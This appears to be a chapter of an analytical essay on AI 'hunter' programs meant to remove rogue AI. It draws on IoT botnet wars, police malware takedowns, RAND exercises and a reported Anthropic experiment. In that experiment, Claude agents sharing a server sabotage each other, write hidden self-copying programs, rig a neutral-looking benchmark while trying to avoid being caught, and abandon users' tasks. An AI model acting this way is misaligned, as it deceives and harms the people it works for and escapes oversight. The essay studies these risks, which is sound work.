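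In *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, Herwig, Harvey and colleagues tracked the Hajime worm for four months in 2018. For most of the first two months, about 40,000 copies were active at a time, and half of all copies lasted less than about five hours. They suspect that devices were restarting and being reinfected, though they could not observe the restarts directly.

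Such a contest can go on indefinitely. Suppose Mirai holds 100,000 devices and Hajime 40,000, and every copy scans at the same speed. When a device restarts, the next worm to reach it will be Mirai five times out of seven. Since Mirai already holds five-sevenths of the devices, neither side gains on average. To increase its share, a worm has to scan faster, survive restarts or find new ways to infect devices.

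Hajime's author tried at least two of these. Mirai began exploiting the router flaw in late November 2016, and Hajime started using it a month later. In March 2018 the author added an attack from a leaked collection of CIA hacking tools, and the number of active copies rose from about 43,000 to 71,000 in roughly an hour. The next day an update let some copies survive a restart. In May the author added another router flaw, ten days after it was published, and the number of active copies passed 95,000.

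Hajime, the self-described protector, never attacked a website in the period that Herwig and colleagues studied, but it generated a great deal of traffic by trying to break into other people's routers. The researchers recorded 125 million failed attempts to exploit the first router flaw, about 97% from Hajime and 3% from Mirai, the criminals' worm. Their method detects only attempts on devices that were not vulnerable, and this flaw was only one of the ways each worm broke in.

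BrickerBot's author, who used the name Janit0r, went further and disabled devices outright. He told reporters that the program first tried to secure a device without harming it and that disabling it was "plan B", according to Help Net Security's *BrickerBot bricked 2 million IoT devices, its author claims*. The program could overwrite a device's storage so that a factory reset did not restore it. Silicon UK reports that he claimed the number of disabled devices rose from about 200,000 in January 2017 to more than two million in late April. By December, when he announced his retirement, he was claiming ten million.

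Nobody outside the project could check these figures. F5, a security company, had noticed a lull in attacks on connected devices in 2017 and wondered whether vigilantes were responsible, but it had too little data to say. Disabling a device ends the fight over it, but it also deprives an owner who may know nothing about botnets of a working device. F5 adds that the owner may well buy a replacement that is just as insecure. Janit0r called the project a technical success but told reporters he had begun to worry about its effect on public opinion, SC Magazine reports. Researchers kept warning about dangerous new botnets that then seemed to come to nothing, so the warnings looked like false alarms.

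Mirai had shrunk to about 100,000 devices by the end of February 2017. Hajime and BrickerBot may have contributed, but the fall was concentrated in a few networks. Three telecoms companies in Colombia, Vietnam and Latin America more widely accounted for about 30% of the fall, and infections on one of their networks dropped by 98.5%. Antonakakis and colleagues think this suggests that the network operators took action. That seems right, since a worm that picks addresses at random, as Hajime did, would have reduced Mirai more evenly. Deutsche Telekom's patches also help explain the fall from the November peak. Janit0r said he was not claiming credit for Mirai's weakness in early 2017.

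### Three agents and one server

The programmers who wrote these worms needed hours or days to respond to a rival. An AI agent can write its response during the fight, on the same machine. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on such fights, based on behaviour it had seen in real use.

Each run used three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. All three had an ordinary programming job, rewriting the same server software on a fourth machine in another language. Each copy had to use a different language from the other two, so at most one could succeed, and none knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic let them work for four hours and ran the test 120 times for each model.

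Every model tested soon concluded that somebody was deliberately obstructing its work. Although nobody had told them to attack anything, the agents protected their own programs and sabotaged the others', using more aggressive methods as the conflict went on. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly searched for a rival's work and stopped it. Some of the programs copied themselves. Agents also disguised their programs as routine system software or as another agent's work.

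Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by outcome. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The remaining runs had not settled when time ran out.

Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and each of those models left dozens of conflicts unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

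The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. In some runs with Mythos 5 and with the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force, then restored the others' access and negotiated. Anthropic concludes that being more capable does not make a model better at cooperating, and that a capable model can use force sooner. An agent that locks out a colleague for ten minutes and then apologises does little harm on a test server, but the same lockout might do serious harm on a hospital's server.

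Agents that stopped fighting usually did so after realising that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They removed their harmful code, explained in shared files what they had done and asked for a human to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote of a program it had hidden, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon". Anthropic suspects that the older models kept escalating because they repeatedly failed to consider what the others were trying to do.

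In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a contest over which language produced the fastest program. The agent working in Rust proposed tests that looked neutral but would probably favour Rust, and wrote in its reasoning that it should not be caught choosing them for that reason. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' tasks.

### How far this applies to hunters

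The agents in Anthropic's experiment fought because of a misunderstanding. A program hunting a real rogue AI would not share that misunderstanding, because its operators would tell it what to remove and why, and it would be right to expect resistance. So the experiment is poor evidence of how often such a program would start a needless fight with its target.

It is much better evidence about what happens when two hunters meet. Suppose an American and a French company both send hunters after the same rogue AI, and both reach the same server. Each finds an unfamiliar program that has broken in, is searching the machine and is stopping other programs, as the rogue AI might. This is close to the position of Anthropic's agents, except that both hunters would have orders to attack. Telling the companies about each other's operations beforehand should help, and so should the signed passes discussed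 earlier, if both hunters check them.

A similar fight could follow a false positive. If a hunter mistakes a legitimate AI agent for a rogue and keeps stopping its programs, the agent may defend itself, as agents with a routine programming job did in the experiment. Its resistance would look like further evidence that it was a rogue. With the detector in the earlier example, false positives outnumber infected machines ten to one, so a hunter could meet more resistance from legitimate agents than from its target.

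The agents' methods are also worrying, because much of the case for police removals and centrally run hunters is that they don't copy themselves. In Anthropic's experiment, agents turned to self-copying programs on their own when simpler methods failed. An AI hunter not designed to replicate might do the same after a rogue AI had shut it down a few times. Its operators would need to prevent this from outside the model, for example by limiting which machines it can reach.

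A truce is a good outcome when three colleagues have conflicting instructions and stop to call a person, but a hunter that agrees to leave a rogue AI alone has failed. The contest between languages shows that agents will sometimes bargain away their users' instructions. But a hunter that never listens would also ignore an innocent agent's explanation. The sensible compromise is to let the hunter suspend its attack and refer the case to a person, but not make agreements of its own. A rogue AI could abuse this by claiming to be innocent, so the compromise gives up some of the hunter's strength to keep it obedient.

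All three agents in each run were also copies of one model with similar powers over the server. A hunter and a rogue AI would probably be different models with unequal resources, a case Anthropic did not test, and the stronger one might win quickly.

### How a hunter could look like an attack

Outsiders may also mistake a hunter for its target. Antonakakis and colleagues link an outage at Deutsche Telekom in November 2016 to the Mirai version that exploited home routers. Janit0r later claimed that BrickerBot was also on the network, cutting vulnerable routers off from the internet so that Mirai could not infect them. F5 counts at least eight other incidents in which the victims blamed criminals building a botnet and Janit0r said BrickerBot was the cause. His claims may be false, but the victims apparently could not tell whether BrickerBot was responsible.

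Mistakes like this could be far more dangerous between governments. In the RAND exercises described earlier, Smith and colleagues asked participants to advise the president during a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services worldwide. At first, nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were still spreading. Fifty people took part over four sessions in 2025, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts.

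Their advice depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Response the participants favoured | What they wanted from China |
|---|---|---|
| **China** | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as the Taiwan Strait | To be deterred |
| **Terrorists** | Build a broad international coalition | To join it |
| **A rogue AI** | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Rapid cooperation |

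The participants thought these responses were mutually exclusive, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking for China's help to contain a rogue AI. The participants also could not easily wait for better evidence, because uncertainty about further attacks made them favour more aggressive action.

In every session, the participants wanted to counterattack once they knew the attacker was a rogue AI. They had no good way to do so, and their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. A hunter/killer AI would be another option. But all the participants played Americans, so the exercises do not show how another government would react if an American counterattack reached its computers.

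Suppose the United States releases a hunter that breaks into servers in China, stops programs and changes passwords. Chinese officials might be in the same position as the American players in the first half of the exercise, with disrupted systems and no confirmed culprit. They might correctly blame the United States for the intrusions, and then blame it for the rogue AI's damage as well. An American explanation would be hard to believe in the middle of a crisis, since a real attacker could give the same one. A hunter built by modifying a captured copy of the rogue AI would be even harder to explain, because the two would share much of their code.

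In the scenario, identifying the culprit took a week. A replicator that doubles every three days would grow about fivefold in that time, so a government might feel pressed to release a hunter before other governments agreed on what they were fighting. The participants wanted a back channel to China for discussing rogue AI, set up before any crisis. The United States could use it to describe a hunter in advance and explain how to recognise and stop it, although the same information might help the rogue AI if it leaked. Asking each country to run the hunter on its own territory would avoid the legal problems of crossing borders and much of the suspicion.

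Some participants suggested that the public might help by destroying potentially dangerous devices. Others objected that people might destroy equipment needed to end the crisis. BrickerBot is a small example of what those critics feared, because its author decided alone which devices were expendable.

Tabletop exercises are weak evidence of what governments would do. These lasted two hours each, and RAND designed the scenario to make the attack hard to attribute. But the participants included people who had held senior posts, and the importance of attribution came up in all four sessions.

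### Removals that provoked no counterattack

None of the police operations described earlier, from Coreflood to PlugX, is known to have provoked a counterattack on the police or the cleaned computers. Qakbot's operators did return, but they looked for new victims and did not try to retake the machines they had lost to the FBI.

The police had an advantage over Jaschan because they took over the control channel before or while they removed the malware. After Netsky deleted a copy of Bagle, Bagle's author still had his tools and could send out an altered version the same day. Qakbot's operators could not send anything to the infected computers because the FBI had replaced their encryption key, and the malware was gone before they could have prepared a reply.

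It also mattered that the police programs did not stay on the machines they cleaned. Netsky, Mirai and Hajime all stayed on the machines they entered and tried to keep others out, so every removal was also an attempt to take a machine from a rival. The FBI's uninstaller removed Qakbot and did not search for other machines. It left nothing behind to keep criminals out, so one who wanted the computer back could infect it again by email.

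Criminals who want money also have little to gain from attacking the police, and some targets had nobody left to respond. PlugX's operators, for example, had abandoned the server that the French company Sekoia took over. Governments whose computers the police cleaned could see which agency was responsible because it announced the operation publicly, usually with foreign partners.

These cases may make removal look safer than it is, because police tend to choose botnets whose control channels they can seize. Malware authors can also respond slowly, by designing their next program to resist removal. Hajime had no central server and obeyed only signed messages. Herwig and colleagues found no way to shut down its communications without also harming the public file-sharing network it used. Earlier police operations gave every malware author a reason to consider such a design, but no evidence shows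 that they prompted Hajime's.

Defenders who never release a worm also provoke new versions of malware. If Hypponen was right, Bagle's author was responding to antivirus companies. When an antivirus company and a malware author try to outdo each other, the company's customers receive another update, whereas two competing worm authors both send more copies to people who wanted neither worm.

A rogue AI that runs its own model would lack most of the features that kept police removals from escalating. It might have no control channel to seize, and each copy could devise its own response without waiting for an author. It could not retire, and the police could not arrest it. If hunters worked through its machines one at a time, the remaining copies could also learn from each attack. Copies of the Toronto worm already shared the passwords they found, and could presumably share a description of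 a hunter as easily.
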